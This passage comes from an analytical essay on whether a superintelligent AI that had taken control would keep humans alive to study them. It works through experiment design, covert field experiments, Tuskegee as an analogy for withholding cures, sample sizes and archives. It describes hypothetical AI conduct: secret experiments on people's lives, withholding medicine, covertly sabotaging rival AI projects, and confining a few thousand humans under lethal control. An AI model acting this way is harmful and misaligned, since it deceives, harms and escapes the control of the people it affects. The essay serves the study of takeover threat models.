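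The best reply to the case for experiments is that the keeper may already understand how humans work. Bareinboim and his co-authors note that someone who knows a system's mechanisms can derive or simulate the answer to any causal question, as physicists can with Newton's laws. This includes counterfactual questions. In one of their invented examples, some patients did not get a drug and died, and a calculation shows that about 2 per cent of them would have lived if they had got it. No experiment could produce this figure, because the patients are dead. A keeper that already understood humans completely could therefore answer questions at all three levels without experiments. But it would also have little reason to study humans, and a keeper that did not yet understand them would probably need experiments to do so.

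### How many experiments a keeper would need

If every causal question needed its own experiment, a keeper might prefer to watch simply because it had too many questions. But it could answer a great many of them with surprisingly few experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find all the causal relations among N variables, such as sleep, income, diet and illness. If the experimenter can randomise as many variables as it likes at once, the answer is

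⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. Fewer would not be enough in the worst case. For N = 1,000 the logarithm is about 9.97, so ten experiments are enough. An experimenter that randomised only one variable at a time would need N − 1, or 999.

Suppose the keeper randomises how long people sleep and leaves their illnesses alone. If the people assigned more sleep fall ill less often, sleep affects illness. But this experiment can't show whether illness affects sleep, because random assignment has replaced whatever normally determines how long people sleep. To test that, the keeper has to either randomise illness instead or observe people without interfering with either.

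To test every pair, the keeper can number the variables from 0 to 999 and write each number in ten binary digits. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one variable of the pair but not the other. The remaining experiments provide the second test.

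This plan is quick, but the people in it would hardly live naturally. In each experiment the keeper would randomly set nearly half of the thousand things it measures about them, perhaps including their job, their bedtime and who shares their house. The plan needs a purely observational round only when the number of variables is a power of two, such as 1,024, so with a thousand variables no group would be left undisturbed. A gentler keeper could randomise at most four variables at a time, but it would then need 499 experiments in the worst case, according to another of the paper's formulas.

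Eberhardt and his co-authors assume that no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables, that the sample is not biased, and that causes never run in circles. Human life often violates these assumptions. For example, lonely people sometimes avoid company, which makes them lonelier. The co-authors also assume perfect data, so they don't estimate how many people each of the ten experiments would need. They conjecture that if there are unmeasured factors, 2 log₂ N experiments are enough for N variables, which would be about twenty for a thousand variables.

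A keeper also probably could not randomise a thousand facts about a person independently. It could decide by lottery whom a woman lives with, but not whether she loves him. Someone forced to live alone is also in a different position from someone who prefers it, so the experiment may measure the effects of force instead of solitude.

An experiment that assigns people by lot to live alone cannot show who would have chosen to. To learn why people choose solitude, or how many do, the keeper has to let some of them choose. Premise 3 is more plausible for questions of this kind, because they are about the choice itself.

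### Why efficient experiments use extremes

The keeper also has to decide which conditions to compare. Suppose it wants to know how food affects strength, and considers daily rations between 1,000 and 3,000 kilocalories. If the relationship is a straight line, the keeper has to estimate the line's slope. The variance of its estimate is

σ² ÷ Σx²

where σ² is the variance in strength among people on the same ration, and x is the distance of each person's ration from the average. A smaller variance means a more precise estimate, so the keeper wants rations far from the average.

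Suppose there are 900 subjects and x is measured in thousands of kilocalories, so that it runs from −1 to 1. If the keeper gives half of them the smallest ration and half the largest, every x² is 1 and the x² values sum to 900. If the keeper instead spreads the rations evenly over the whole range, the average x² is one third and the sum is 300. The even spread would therefore need three times as many people, 2,700, to be as precise as using only the two ends.

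People who choose their own food provide even less information, because most of them eat similar amounts. If their intake averages 2,000 kilocalories with a standard deviation of 250, the average x² is one sixteenth. The keeper would need 14,400 of them to learn as much as it would from 900 people at the ends, even if how much they ate were unrelated to anything else that affected strength.

The formula also rewards a wider range. If the keeper doubled the distance between the two rations, the variance would fall to a quarter.

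All this assumes that the relationship is a straight line. Suppose a keeper compares people who sleep three hours a night with people who sleep fifteen, and finds both groups equally unhealthy. A line through the two points is flat, so the keeper would conclude that sleep has no effect on health. To detect a curve, it also needs people who sleep an amount in between. For a simple curve with one bend, a standard design puts a third of the subjects in the middle and a third at each end, which still leaves two thirds at the extremes.

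Extreme conditions can also change the process under study. A starving man is weak, but he may also steal, stop sleeping or think about nothing but food. If the weakest subjects die before the keeper tests them, the survivors will make the small ration look less harmful than it is. A keeper that wanted to know what an extra slice of bread does for a well-fed person would have no good reason to starve anybody, unless it already knew that the same linear relationship held down to starvation.

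Some people worry that a curious AI would preserve poverty and disease, or create them, to see how people cope. Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* describes a seemingly satirical scenario in which half of humanity flourishes and the other half suffers as a control group. The mathematics gives the worry some support, because a keeper would divide its subjects in exactly this way if it assumed a straight-line relationship between living conditions and how people fare, and compared the best life with the worst.

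It would not need half of humanity, though. If 900 people give it a precise enough answer, using eight billion would waste effort. Many questions can also be studied without misery. To compare two ways of teaching children to read, the keeper needs two sorts of school, and both could be pleasant. The efficiency of extremes is therefore a reason to expect some hardship under a curious keeper, perhaps a great deal if it had thousands of questions about hunger, grief and fear, but it does not imply that most people would suffer.

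A keeper may be more likely to preserve hardship than to create it, because preserving it takes less work. By curing malaria in a randomly chosen half of the world's affected villages, it could learn what the disease does to people without infecting anyone. People in the other half would stay ill until the keeper had learned enough. Doctors running a trial usually offer a treatment to everyone once they know it works, but a keeper that valued people only as a source of data would have no reason to.

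### One history is a sample of one

The keeper has a much smaller sample for questions about whole societies than for questions about individuals. The Industrial Revolution began once, and nobody can rerun the eighteenth century without coal to see whether it would have happened anyway. Countries differ, but they trade, fight and copy each other's laws, so they are not independent trials.

Experiments inside one society have the same problem. If a keeper gave money to a random half of a town, prices might rise for the other half too, which would make the comparison misleading. According to *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026), one condition an experiment has to meet is that what happens to one subject must not depend on what the experimenter does to another. Laboratory researchers can put people in separate cubicles, but a keeper that wanted to study money, voting or religion would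 have to separate entire societies.

Suppose the AI wants to know whether compulsory voting reduces years at war, and that years at war per century have a standard deviation of 20 among societies with the same voting laws. If it compares one society of each kind, the standard error of the difference is √(20² + 20²), or about 28 years, so it learns almost nothing. With a hundred of each, the standard error falls to about 2.8 years. The number of people in each society hardly matters, because even a society of a billion people provides only one observation.

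A keeper with eight billion people could divide them into 200 societies of 40 million, about the population of Canada. It would then have to prevent contact between them, so nobody could emigrate, phone a cousin abroad or read foreign news, all of which people did in 2020. Each society might run its own affairs, but it would represent only a country cut off from the rest of the world. A keeper that wanted many societies like the whole modern world would need many worlds, which would take far more resources.

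The arrangement could still leave many people alone. If the keeper changed the voting law in a hundred societies and left the other hundred as they were for comparison, half of humanity would be undisturbed except for the borders. But the keeper could instead compare two changes with each other, such as compulsory voting and no voting, and then no society would be left alone.

### Experiments in ordinary surroundings

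Monkey Hill and the captive wolves showed how badly an artificial setting can mislead researchers. Researchers can still experiment by intervening in ordinary settings, as economists have done for decades. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field Experiments*, argue that it is wrong to think of field experiments as less controlled laboratory experiments. They distinguish four types, which differ in who takes part, where, and what the subjects know.

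| Type | Subjects | Setting | Do they know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Usually students | Artificial | Yes |
| Artefactual field experiment | People from the group of interest, such as farmers | Artificial | Yes |
| Framed field experiment | People from the group of interest | Ordinary tasks with real stakes | Yes |
| Natural field experiment | People from the group of interest | Everyday life | No |

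In all four, the researcher decides at random who gets which treatment. List describes the difference between a laboratory result and the effect in ordinary life as the sum of four errors:

laboratory result − effect in ordinary life = error from the wrong people + error from the setting + error from being watched + error from who agrees to take part

A natural field experiment removes all four for the people and place it studies, but it does not show that the result holds elsewhere.

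These errors can be large. In the dictator game, the experimenter gives one person money, and that person decides how much to pass on to someone else. In the usual laboratory version, people pass on about 20 per cent. List cites an experiment in which the subjects earned the money first and were completely anonymous, and more than 95 per cent of them gave nothing. List also ran an experiment at a sports card show, where he sent buyers to the dealers. The relation between the price the buyers offered and the quality they got changed sharply when the dealers knew they were being studied.

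Natural field experiments could solve both of a keeper's main problems, because the subjects would behave normally and random assignment would deal with confounders. Suppose the keeper secretly makes small flats cheaper in a randomly chosen half of its towns, and the share of people living alone there rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If living alone raised the risk of death by 18 percentage points, the death rate in those towns would rise by about 1.8 points. If living alone had no effect, the death rate would not change. This could avoid the objection about forced solitude, because everyone would still choose where to live, although the keeper would have influenced the choice. The method works only if cheaper flats affect deaths in no other way, and they might, since the tenants would also have more money for food. It also measures the effect of living alone only for people whom a lower rent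 can persuade to do so.

List does not think field experiments can replace the laboratory. In everyday life workers swap shifts, people throw away letters unopened, and those who are doing badly may drop out of the records. Experimenters also have to take the setting as it is, whereas in a laboratory they can build the exact situation that a theory describes. An AI with hidden cameras everywhere would lose few people from its records, but it could still make only changes that people would attribute to something else. It could not secretly raise a child without language in an ordinary family. Experiments like that would need something closer to a laboratory, where people would not live in ordinary surroundings.

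For everyone else, ordinary surroundings would not show that the keeper was leaving them alone. Companies such as Google, Amazon, Netflix and Uber already run thousands of field experiments on their customers, as List points out, and those customers go about their lives as usual. A keeper could experiment on much more than prices and web pages. It might lose a woman's job application, seat a friendly stranger next to her on the train and delay her mother's diagnosis by a month, deciding each by lottery. Her town would look normal to her, and its statistics might still match the old records. Her life would be representative, and she would make her own decisions, but the keeper would have disturbed her life.

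The wolves and the mice therefore support a weaker claim than premise 3 needs. They give a keeper a reason to provide normal families, germs and neighbours, but no reason to stop interfering once it has provided them. Too much interference would eventually make the town unlike the places the keeper wanted to learn about, so it would have some reason for restraint. But if each experiment was small, it could run a great many before this became a problem. If it ran a thousand, each interfering with a randomly chosen one per cent of humanity, the average person would be in ten, and only about 345,000 of eight billion people would be in none.

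## Whether a natural life would be a good life

The people an AI kept could still be miserable even if it could answer its questions only by studying natural lives, and so ran no experiments and deliberately caused no hardship. In the 2012 LessWrong discussion about an AI that studies its own origins, one contributor objected that a scientific motive would not protect people's quality of life or lifespan. The contributor thought that, if anything, it would favor poor conditions and short lives, since those were normal for most of history.

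The objection is sound, because wanting accurate data gives an AI no reason to prefer pleasant lives to unpleasant ones. But how much people would suffer depends on which sense of "natural" the AI uses.

### Lives like those of the past

A keeper that wants representative lives has to choose which period they represent. *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan, 2007) compiles death records for several peoples who lived by foraging, with little or no access to modern medicine. It also includes Sweden in the 1750s, then a preindustrial farming country, for comparison.

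| Population | Life expectancy at birth | Reach age 15 | Reach age 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agta (Philippines) | 21 years | 45% | 26% |
| Hiwi (Venezuela) | 27 years | 53% | 29% |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 34 years | 57% | 40% |
| !Kung (southern Africa) | 36 years | 59% | 39% |
| Ache (Paraguay) | 37 years | 66% | 43% |
| Sweden, 1751–59 | 34 years | 60% | 43% |

Global life expectancy is now about 73 years, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Child deaths must be far rarer today than they once were in Sweden, where two in five children died before 15. At that rate, the survivors would have to live to about 120 on average for life expectancy to reach 73.

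A life expectancy of 34 does not mean that adults died at 34. Swedes who reached 15 could expect another 40 years, which would take them to 55. If the children who died had lived for two years on average, the overall figure is

0.60 × 55 + 0.40 × 2 ≈ 34 years

A keeper that saved every Swedish child and changed nothing else would raise life expectancy from 34 to 55. Many adult foragers also grew old. Gurven and Kaplan found that the most common age of death for adults was about 70, and that people remained vigorous until then.

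Whether the keeper could save the children depends on what it is studying. Gurven and Kaplan describe the risk of death at any age as a sum of three parts:

risk of death = risk that falls during childhood + constant risk + risk that rises with age

A keeper interested only in how people age needs to preserve the third part. It could vaccinate every infant and still learn most of what it wanted, although some of the children it saved might become frailer adults than the rest. But a keeper that wanted to know how parents lived in 1755, including how many children they had and how they prayed, would have to let two in five of those children die.

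Choosing a way of life would also leave open how violent people's lives would be. The anthropologist John Hawks reports in *High adult mortality in some contemporary hunter-gatherers* that before contact with outsiders about one in 100 Hiwi died from homicide or war each year, compared with about one in 3,000 !Kung. Over thirty years, ignoring other causes of death, that is a risk of about 26 per cent for the Hiwi and 1 per cent for the !Kung. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* argues that the Hiwi may resemble Old Stone Age people more closely than the foragers researchers cite most often do.

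One proposed explanation for the difference is that colonial governments in Africa suppressed wars between groups. That can't be the whole explanation, because killings within groups were also rarer in Africa. But if it is partly right, outsiders had helped make some of the foragers more peaceful, so a keeper that wanted undisturbed foragers might have to tolerate more killing than anthropologists saw among the !Kung.

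An AI with a general interest in humans might try to sample their whole past. Humans have existed for about 250,000 years and farmed for about 10,000, so if the AI picked moments at random, about 96 per cent would come before farming. If it picked people at random, most would come after farming began, because farming feeds far more people. Either way, most of its subjects would live without antibiotics.

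An AI that wanted to understand humans as it found them would choose the present, which would be much better for most people, but it would still have to choose a place. Gurven and Kaplan note that life expectancy in the first years of this century was 82 years in Japan and 39 in Zambia, and a fair sample of the world would have included both.

### What leaving people alone rules out

An AI that leaves people's lives undisturbed does not hurt anyone, but it also does not rescue a drowning child. If it regularly rescued children, it would no longer know how many would drown without its help, and parents might stop watching their children.

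The more an AI keeper could do for people, the more help it would withhold by leaving them to live naturally. A biologist who watches a sick chimpanzee may not know how to cure it, but an AI that could cure every cancer would be watching people die when it could quickly provide a cure.

The AI would probably make an exception and intervene in disasters that threatened the whole population, since it would lose its source of data if everyone died. But a disease that killed one person in twenty would still leave it with billions of subjects, and perhaps with interesting data on how people grieve. Its interest in humans would give it a reason to preserve the population, but little reason to protect any particular person.

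### The Tuskegee study

Doctors have withheld help from people for this reason. In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute, began to study the effects of untreated syphilis on men in Macon County, Alabama. The study involved 600 Black men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without, according to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The men with syphilis already had it when the study began, and the doctors did not infect anyone, according to CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*.

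In *Racism and Research* (1978), the historian Allan Brandt shows how researchers used the idea of nature to justify leaving men with syphilis untreated. An earlier survey had found a high rate of syphilis in the county and concluded that mass treatment was feasible, but the money ran out after the economy collapsed in 1929. Taliaferro Clark, who had written the survey's report, saw the untreated men as a "ready-made situation". He and his colleagues regarded their work as a "study in nature", in which they would only observe what would happen anyway.

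The Tuskegee doctors had good reason to know what would happen to untreated men. Between 1890 and 1910, a doctor in Oslo withheld treatment from almost two thousand syphilis patients because he thought the mercury then in use was worthless, and a later study followed up 473 of them. As many as 70 per cent of people with syphilis seemed to get through life without trouble from it, but the others risked heart disease, insanity and early death. J. E. Moore, a leading specialist who advised the Tuskegee doctors, wrote in his 1933 textbook that treating latent syphilis reduced the risk of relapse, progression or death from 25–30 per cent to about 5 per cent. Among 399 men, that would mean about 20 bad outcomes instead of roughly 100 to 120.

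Sources disagree about how the doctors came to withhold treatment. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study* says that they began by treating people and changed the plan when costs rose. Brandt writes that they never intended to treat the men they selected. The stated purpose also varies. The Surgeon General hoped to learn whether latent syphilis needed treatment, whereas CDC's older page *The Tuskegee Timeline* says that the Service hoped to justify treatment programmes for Black people. Even if it did, the men in the study did not benefit.

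Brandt objects that this was never a study in nature, because the doctors changed the men's situation as soon as they diagnosed them. The doctors also lied to the men. The men came because they were offered treatment for "bad blood", a local term for syphilis and several other ailments. To keep them interested, the doctors gave most of them an ineffective mercury ointment and described a painful, purely diagnostic spinal tap as a special treatment. Some of the younger men apparently received small doses of a drug that did work, so even the claim that the men were untreated was not quite true.

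The doctors had assumed that the men would never get treatment anyway. Brandt traces this assumption to the racist medical opinion of the time that Black people would not seek treatment or keep it up. The doctors' own work contradicted it, since far more people in the county had already sought treatment than the doctors expected, and hardly any of the men dropped out while they thought they were receiving care. Brandt calls the assumption a self-fulfilling prophecy because the study kept the men from getting treatment.

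The doctors had planned to finish the study in six months, but it went on for forty years. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment for syphilis and was becoming widely available. The doctors did not offer it to the men, and the Service tried several times to prevent them from getting treatment. A man cured by penicillin could no longer show what untreated syphilis does, so the study would have lost data. In 1969 a government committee decided that the work should continue. It ended only in 1972, after the Associated Press reported on it. By then at least 28 men, and perhaps more than 100, had died directly of syphilis. An official panel judged the study ethically unjustified and its results meagre compared with the known risks.

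### How far the comparison holds

An AI keeper would closely resemble the Tuskegee doctors in one respect. The doctors wanted to observe the natural course of syphilis, and effective treatment would have stopped it. A keeper that wanted to know how often humans die of heart disease would have the same reason to withhold a cure, and not to prevent any other disease, accident or crime it studied.

The comparison with Tuskegee fails in other ways, and not all the differences favour the AI. The doctors shared the racism of their profession, whereas an AI might have no contempt for anyone. But its lack of contempt would make little difference to the people it kept if it had no concern for them either. The men at Tuskegee also lived in a society whose newspapers and officials could eventually stop the study, while humans under an AI's control could not appeal to anyone more powerful than the AI.

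The most important difference is that humans had developed penicillin, and by the 1950s an American with syphilis could ordinarily expect to receive it. If the doctors had left the men alone, some of them would have gone to a clinic and got well. By preventing this, the Service stopped the men's lives from taking their usual course and kept them in the conditions of 1932.

People left undisturbed would keep their own doctors and any medicines they invented. The AI would withhold only its own help. A great many people could still die as a result, but this would not be as bad as the Tuskegee syphilis study, unless the AI wanted their lives to stay representative of a particular year and so withheld medicines invented later.

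### Lives that people direct themselves

Suppose a keeper recreates the Sweden of 1755, and a farmer's daughter notices that milkmaids who have caught cowpox do not get smallpox. In real history, that observation led to the first vaccine. If she scratches cowpox into children's arms, more of them will survive, families will change, and within a generation the village will no longer be typical of 1755. To preserve the period, the keeper would have to discredit her or make sure her first patients died.

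Preventing every such change would deprive people of a great deal. Gurven and Kaplan note that average life expectancy has risen by almost three months a year for the past 160 years, largely because of better sanitation, food and public health. At that rate, if a keeper stopped a society from changing for a century, its people would miss out on nearly 25 years of life each.

A keeper that wanted to see where humanity goes, as Musk hopes an AI will, would have no such motive. It would want the girl to succeed, and the lives of the people it watched might improve for centuries without its help. This version of the argument is the best one for the people being kept.

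Even an AI that let people live naturally would have to restrict them in some way, because people who are free to invent things may invent another superintelligence, which could compete with the AI or destroy it. None of the writers who expect an AI to keep humans for study discusses this case, but the AI would probably sabotage such projects secretly or forbid them openly. People could then choose their own jobs, partners and religions, but they could not choose to leave the AI's control.

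### What the keeper would have reason to preserve

A keeper would want to observe some of the things people value most. If it studies friendship, it has to let people keep their friends. If it studies how people choose careers, they need careers to choose from and some hope that the choice will matter. A keeper that needed people to have freedom, relationships and a sense of purpose would have a selfish reason not to take these away, which captors usually lack.

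This partly answers the comparison of humans to livestock in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that even farmers who are fond of their cattle do not let them mate as they please, because breeding affects the farm's profits. But an AI collecting data on whom people choose to marry would have to let them choose.

However, the keeper needs these things to be ordinary, whether or not they are good. It would need friendships that end in betrayal as well as those that last, and marriages in which one partner beats the other. It would have no reason to comfort a widow if widows usually grieve alone. The amount of freedom people ordinarily have has also varied. Many of the people in Alabama in 1850 were slaves, and a keeper that reproduced that population faithfully would have to reproduce slavery.

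Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that pressure on factory farms to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens, and that someone who cares only about cheap eggs has no reason to join them. They conclude that an AI would have to care about humans at least a little to keep them alive and well. This is too strong if "well" means only as well as most people lived in 2020, since a keeper that wanted facts about 2020 would have to provide that much. But they are right that an interest in data would not lead the keeper to improve on that standard.

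A natural life might be good enough for many people. Most would presumably choose the life they had in 2020 over death, and a keeper that didn't interfere would let them keep that life. But others would be much worse off than they needed to be. Someone dying of motor neurone disease in an ordinary hospital would have good reason to resent a keeper that could cure her but chose to observe her instead.

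### Peoples who refuse contact

Leaving people alone can also serve them. PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) reports that at least 196 Indigenous groups in ten countries live without contact with the outside world, most of them in the South American countries that share the Amazon rainforest. The campaign group behind that count wants governments to keep outsiders away from them. These groups know about the outside world and reject it, according to Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025). Some resist contact forcefully. In 2018 someone shot an American missionary who had repeatedly tried to reach the people of North Sentinel Island, as Latin America Bureau's *Profit seeking threatens to wipe out the world's last uncontacted tribes* recounts.

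There are strong reasons for the policy. Gurven and Kaplan note that 33 of 105 isolated groups in Brazil became extinct between 1900 and 1957. Logging, mining, drilling and other extractive industries now threaten 90 per cent of uncontacted groups, according to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025). Popular Science's *Half of all uncontacted Indigenous tribes may disappear by 2036* quotes Survival International's claim that such peoples "thrive and survive" when outsiders respect their rights.

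Many children may die among peoples who refuse all contact, although campaigners say these peoples thrive. Nobody has reliable death records for them, but the foragers in the table had little modern medicine, and about two in five of their children died before 15. Some foragers lived longer after they settled. Life expectancy among the Ache rose from 37 years in the forest to 50 on reservations, and among the !Kung it also reached 50 in a later period. Among the Hiwi it hardly changed, at 27 years before and 28 after. These figures may make contact look better than it was, because they cannot include groups that contact wiped out.

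A defender of no-contact policies can accept all this and still support them, because contact is dangerous and the people concerned do not want it. A keeper might follow the same rules to protect its data, but it would have different reasons to consider when somebody asked for help. If a man walked out of the forest with a sick child and asked for a doctor, a government that had stayed away for his people's sake could send one, taking care not to bring in infections, while the keeper would have a reason to refuse.

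An AI could probably also help people without infecting them, which removes much of the danger that justifies leaving isolated peoples alone. To justify withholding help, it would then have to rely on people's refusal. But people cannot refuse help from a keeper they do not know about, and a keeper that hid to see their ordinary behaviour could not ask them whether they wanted to be left alone.

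## How much data would be enough, and whether recordings would do

A keeper that refused to send a doctor would be protecting its data, but once it had enough data, it would have no reason to do so, or to keep anyone alive. Premise 4 assumes that this point is a long way off. Whether that is true depends on how quickly an AI could learn what it wanted from humans, and on whether it could store data to learn from later.

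### What more data are worth

Decision theorists consider data worth collecting only if the data could improve a decision or a prediction enough to justify the effort of collecting it.

Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips is about to meet a species that evolved much as humans did. Trading with them will gain it 100 tons of paperclips if they keep their promises and lose it 100 tons if they don't. If it avoids them, it gains and loses nothing. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they are honest.

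expected gain from trading now = 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 tons

expected gain if it finds out first = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 tons

Knowing the answer is therefore worth 40 tons. Studying humans would be worth less, because humans could show the AI only roughly what to expect from aliens.

Suppose a few centuries of study have made the AI 99 per cent sure that such species are honest. It would gain 98 tons on average by trading at once, and complete certainty would raise this to 99, so everything it could still learn is worth one ton. If it had decided to avoid the aliens whatever it found, the information would be worth nothing.

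An AI that is curious about humans for their own sake isn't trying to improve a decision, so this calculation does not apply to it. But it too would learn less and less from each additional person.

### A thousand people and eight billion

Suppose a keeper wants to know what share of humans would lie to spare a friend's feelings, and the true share is near one half. If it tests n people picked at random, the standard error, which is the typical size of its mistake, is

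√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

The last column of the table shows how much the keeper's uncertainty falls, which is how Orseau's information-seeking agent would measure information. The figures are for a keeper that at first considers every share equally likely.

| People tested | Standard error | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 percentage points | about 4 bits |
| 1 million | 0.05 percentage points | about 5 bits more |
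| 8 billion | 0.0006 percentage points | about 6.5 bits more |

Each extra bit of information halves the standard error, which requires four times as many people. On average, the keeper learns about five million times as much from a person in the first thousand as from a person in the last row. It is also hard to think of a decision that would depend on whether the share was 50 per cent or 50.05 per cent.

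The last row treats everyone alive as a sample of humans in general, including those not yet born. A keeper that cared only about the people alive today would have no sampling error once it had tested them all. But testing more people would not correct the bias from an unrepresentative setting.

### When large numbers help

If one person in a million has a trait, about 8,000 people alive today carry it. If a keeper picked 5,000 people at random and let everyone else die, the chance of including even one carrier would be only about 1 in 200. But a keeper that knew which trait it wanted could find the carriers first and keep some of them. It would need billions of people only to avoid losing traits it had not noticed yet.

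An AI could not select people for rare events, because nobody can tell in advance which child will found a religion. *AI Needs Us?* similarly argues, in reply to the suggestion that an AI could manage with statistics, that a small invention or a change in culture might disrupt a model that had worked well until then. Suppose a type of event happens once in a trillion years of human life. An AI that kept eight billion people would see one about every 125 years, while an AI that kept 5,000 would wait about 200 million years.

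Measuring interactions between traits also takes large samples. Suppose the keeper knows how much loneliness harms people on average, and wants to know whether it harms the poor more than the rich. It estimates the effect separately in each half of its sample, which doubles the variance of each estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again, so the keeper needs four times as many people for the same precision. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, it needs sixteen times as many to detect it equally reliably.

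This still does not take eight billion people unless the keeper wants to study many traits at once. Thirty yes-or-no traits have about a billion combinations, so humanity could supply seven or eight people for each if it were spread evenly. With 33 traits there are more combinations than people, so even all of humanity would not include every one. But the keeper could probably predict most of the effects of most combinations from smaller groups of traits.

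The best reason to keep billions of people is that some institutions exist only at a large scale. Five thousand people can have a school and perhaps a newspaper, but not an airline industry or a stock exchange. An AI that wanted to understand such institutions would need many societies of tens of millions of people each, since each society provides only one observation.

Even then, the AI might be able to watch fewer people for longer. Watching one country of 40 million for 10,000 years would cover as many years of human life as watching 200 such countries for 50 years. The AI would learn less about most questions from the longer study, because each generation inherits its laws and banks from the one before, but the study would need far less land.

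### One generation or billions of years

In the 2012 LessWrong discussion, the contributor who thought one generation would be enough pointed out that a human generation is short compared with the time an AI might exist. The defender of the argument about aliens expected the study to take billions of years.

One generation is long enough to estimate how many people lie to their friends, but a language can take centuries to split in two, as can a religion to change after its founder's death. Good archives would already give an AI some examples of these changes, though it might well want more. The first estimate therefore seems too low for an AI with a serious interest in history.

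The defender's estimate has a different problem. Suppose an AI learns 100 useful facts from humans in the first ten years, and another 100 each time the length of the study grows tenfold. It would never run out of facts, but after a billion years it would have only 900, and the last hundred would have taken 900 million years, or nine million years each. An AI could easily agree that humans were an inexhaustible source of facts and still stop studying them after a century.

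Nobody knows whether learning about humans would slow down in this way. People might keep inventing things the AI had not foreseen, and a growing civilisation might do so faster. But the critic's 2012 reply applies either way, because the AI would still have to learn more from humans than from any other use of the same resources.

A reader of *AI Needs Us?* raised the same problem using pi. Nobody can know further digits of pi without computing them, so by the post's reasoning an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would build ever larger computers to compute them, and could use the atoms in humans to do it. The post's author answered that a superintelligence would prefer complex subjects such as humanity to simple ones such as pi. The reader replied that the most interesting things are those made to be interesting, and that humans, like rocks, just happen to exist.

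*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, which its author presents as speculative, gives a reason for an AI to study what already exists. A chess program that plays against itself only works out the consequences of rules it already has. To learn new patterns in the world, an AI has to observe something it did not generate, and human civilisation is the richest known source of such patterns. Some pattern in human life might one day help a paperclip maximiser win a competition with a screwdriver maximiser from another star. The author expects such an AI to leave Earth quietly, spare the planet and its surroundings, and leave part of itself behind to watch.

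The author argues unusually directly that an AI would let people live undisturbed, because interference would contaminate the data. Sterilising Mars probes, one of the post's examples, does show people taking care not to spoil what they want to study, but space agencies also drill holes in Martian rock. A commenter asked how likely it was that a happy society with little interference would be the best source of novelty a superhuman mind could devise, when it could instead force people to be creative or engineer more obedient creatures. The author's reply about contamination works if the AI wants to know what humans do when left alone, but not if it simply wants new patterns, since forced labourers and engineered creatures could also produce them.

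### How little humans would have to teach

Even a little information might be reason enough for an AI to keep humans if doing so took almost no resources. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would kill everyone because it could use the energy in living things and the sun, and because humans might build a rival superintelligence. A commenter guessed that killing humans would increase the AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, and thought that keeping the Earth livable would delay its expansion by something like a month. Another commenter listed the value of humans for science among the reasons that might outweigh such small losses.

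If these guesses are right, the 2012 critic's objection is much weaker. Studying humans would only have to be better than whatever else the AI would do with its last billionth of matter and energy, and by then it would presumably have built all the more useful laboratories. But a delay could be a bigger problem for the AI than giving up that matter, especially if it was young and competing with others.

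But a keeper would have alternatives to keeping everyone. It should prefer living people to an archive only if

value of what living people add to the archive > resources for the people − resources for the archive

A good archive could contain most of what the AI wanted to know. Keeping people alive would then be worthwhile to the AI only if the remaining information were worth the resources they used. Once the AI had decided to keep a few thousand people, the same comparison would apply to each additional person.

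### Keeping a few thousand people

A reply to the 2023 open letter is written as a case against preserving humanity, and it compares humans with three-toed sloths. The writer argues that conserving sloths requires only a few thousand of them, not a billion, and suggests keeping a few thousand humans in a space habitat, where the AI could cut off the air or release sedatives if they caused trouble.

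The masses in the table are Turchin's, and the last column is an inference from the arithmetic above.

| What the AI keeps | Mass | What it could no longer study directly |
|---|---|---|
| Information about humans | A few milligrams | Anything that needs a living person |
| A small group in a space base | Several thousand tons at most | Most rare traits and all large institutions |
| Everyone, in a space station | About 100 billion tons | Human life on Earth |
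| The Earth and everyone on it | 6 × 10²¹ tons | Nothing |

Keeping the small group takes roughly a trillion times as much mass as storing the information, and preserving the Earth takes about a billion billion times as much as keeping the small group. Turchin notes that the Earth weighs nearly as much as all the other rocky planets together, so an AI that wanted to build a shell of machines around the sun quickly would have a reason to use it. He adds that the Earth's gravity may make its minerals harder to use than those of asteroids.

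His figure for information may be too low for brain scans. He expects a few milligrams to store exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). If a scan of one brain takes up 100 terabytes and a milligram stores one exabyte, storing scans of eight billion brains would take about 800 grams of material, which is several hundred thousand times his estimate but would still fit in a shoebox.

A few thousand people would preserve human bodies and most common genes fairly well. If people paired at random, a group of N would lose about 1/(2N) of its genetic variation to chance in each generation. A group of 5,000 would lose about a tenth in 1,000 generations, whereas a group of 50 would lose nearly two thirds in 100. The AI could slow the loss further with frozen eggs and sperm.

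The group's way of life would be much less representative. A population that small would have no big cities and few strangers, and jobs such as corporate accounting would disappear along with the companies. It also could not keep most of the world's languages in use. If the AI chose 5,000 people who each spoke a different language, none of them would have anyone to speak it with. A small group would mainly suit a keeper that wanted to study bodies, brains or small communities, and such a keeper would have less reason to let people live as they did in 2020.

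### What recordings can and cannot do

An archive can preserve facts about the past that living people can't replace. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) proposes keeping a copy of humanity's cultural, scientific and technological progress on the Moon, in case a disaster on Earth destroys much of it. Computer Weekly describes an archive of this kind on a stack of 25 nickel discs about as thick as a single DVD. Its digital layers hold 30 million pages, including Wikipedia, some 30,000 books from private and academic collections, and dictionaries of 5,000 languages.

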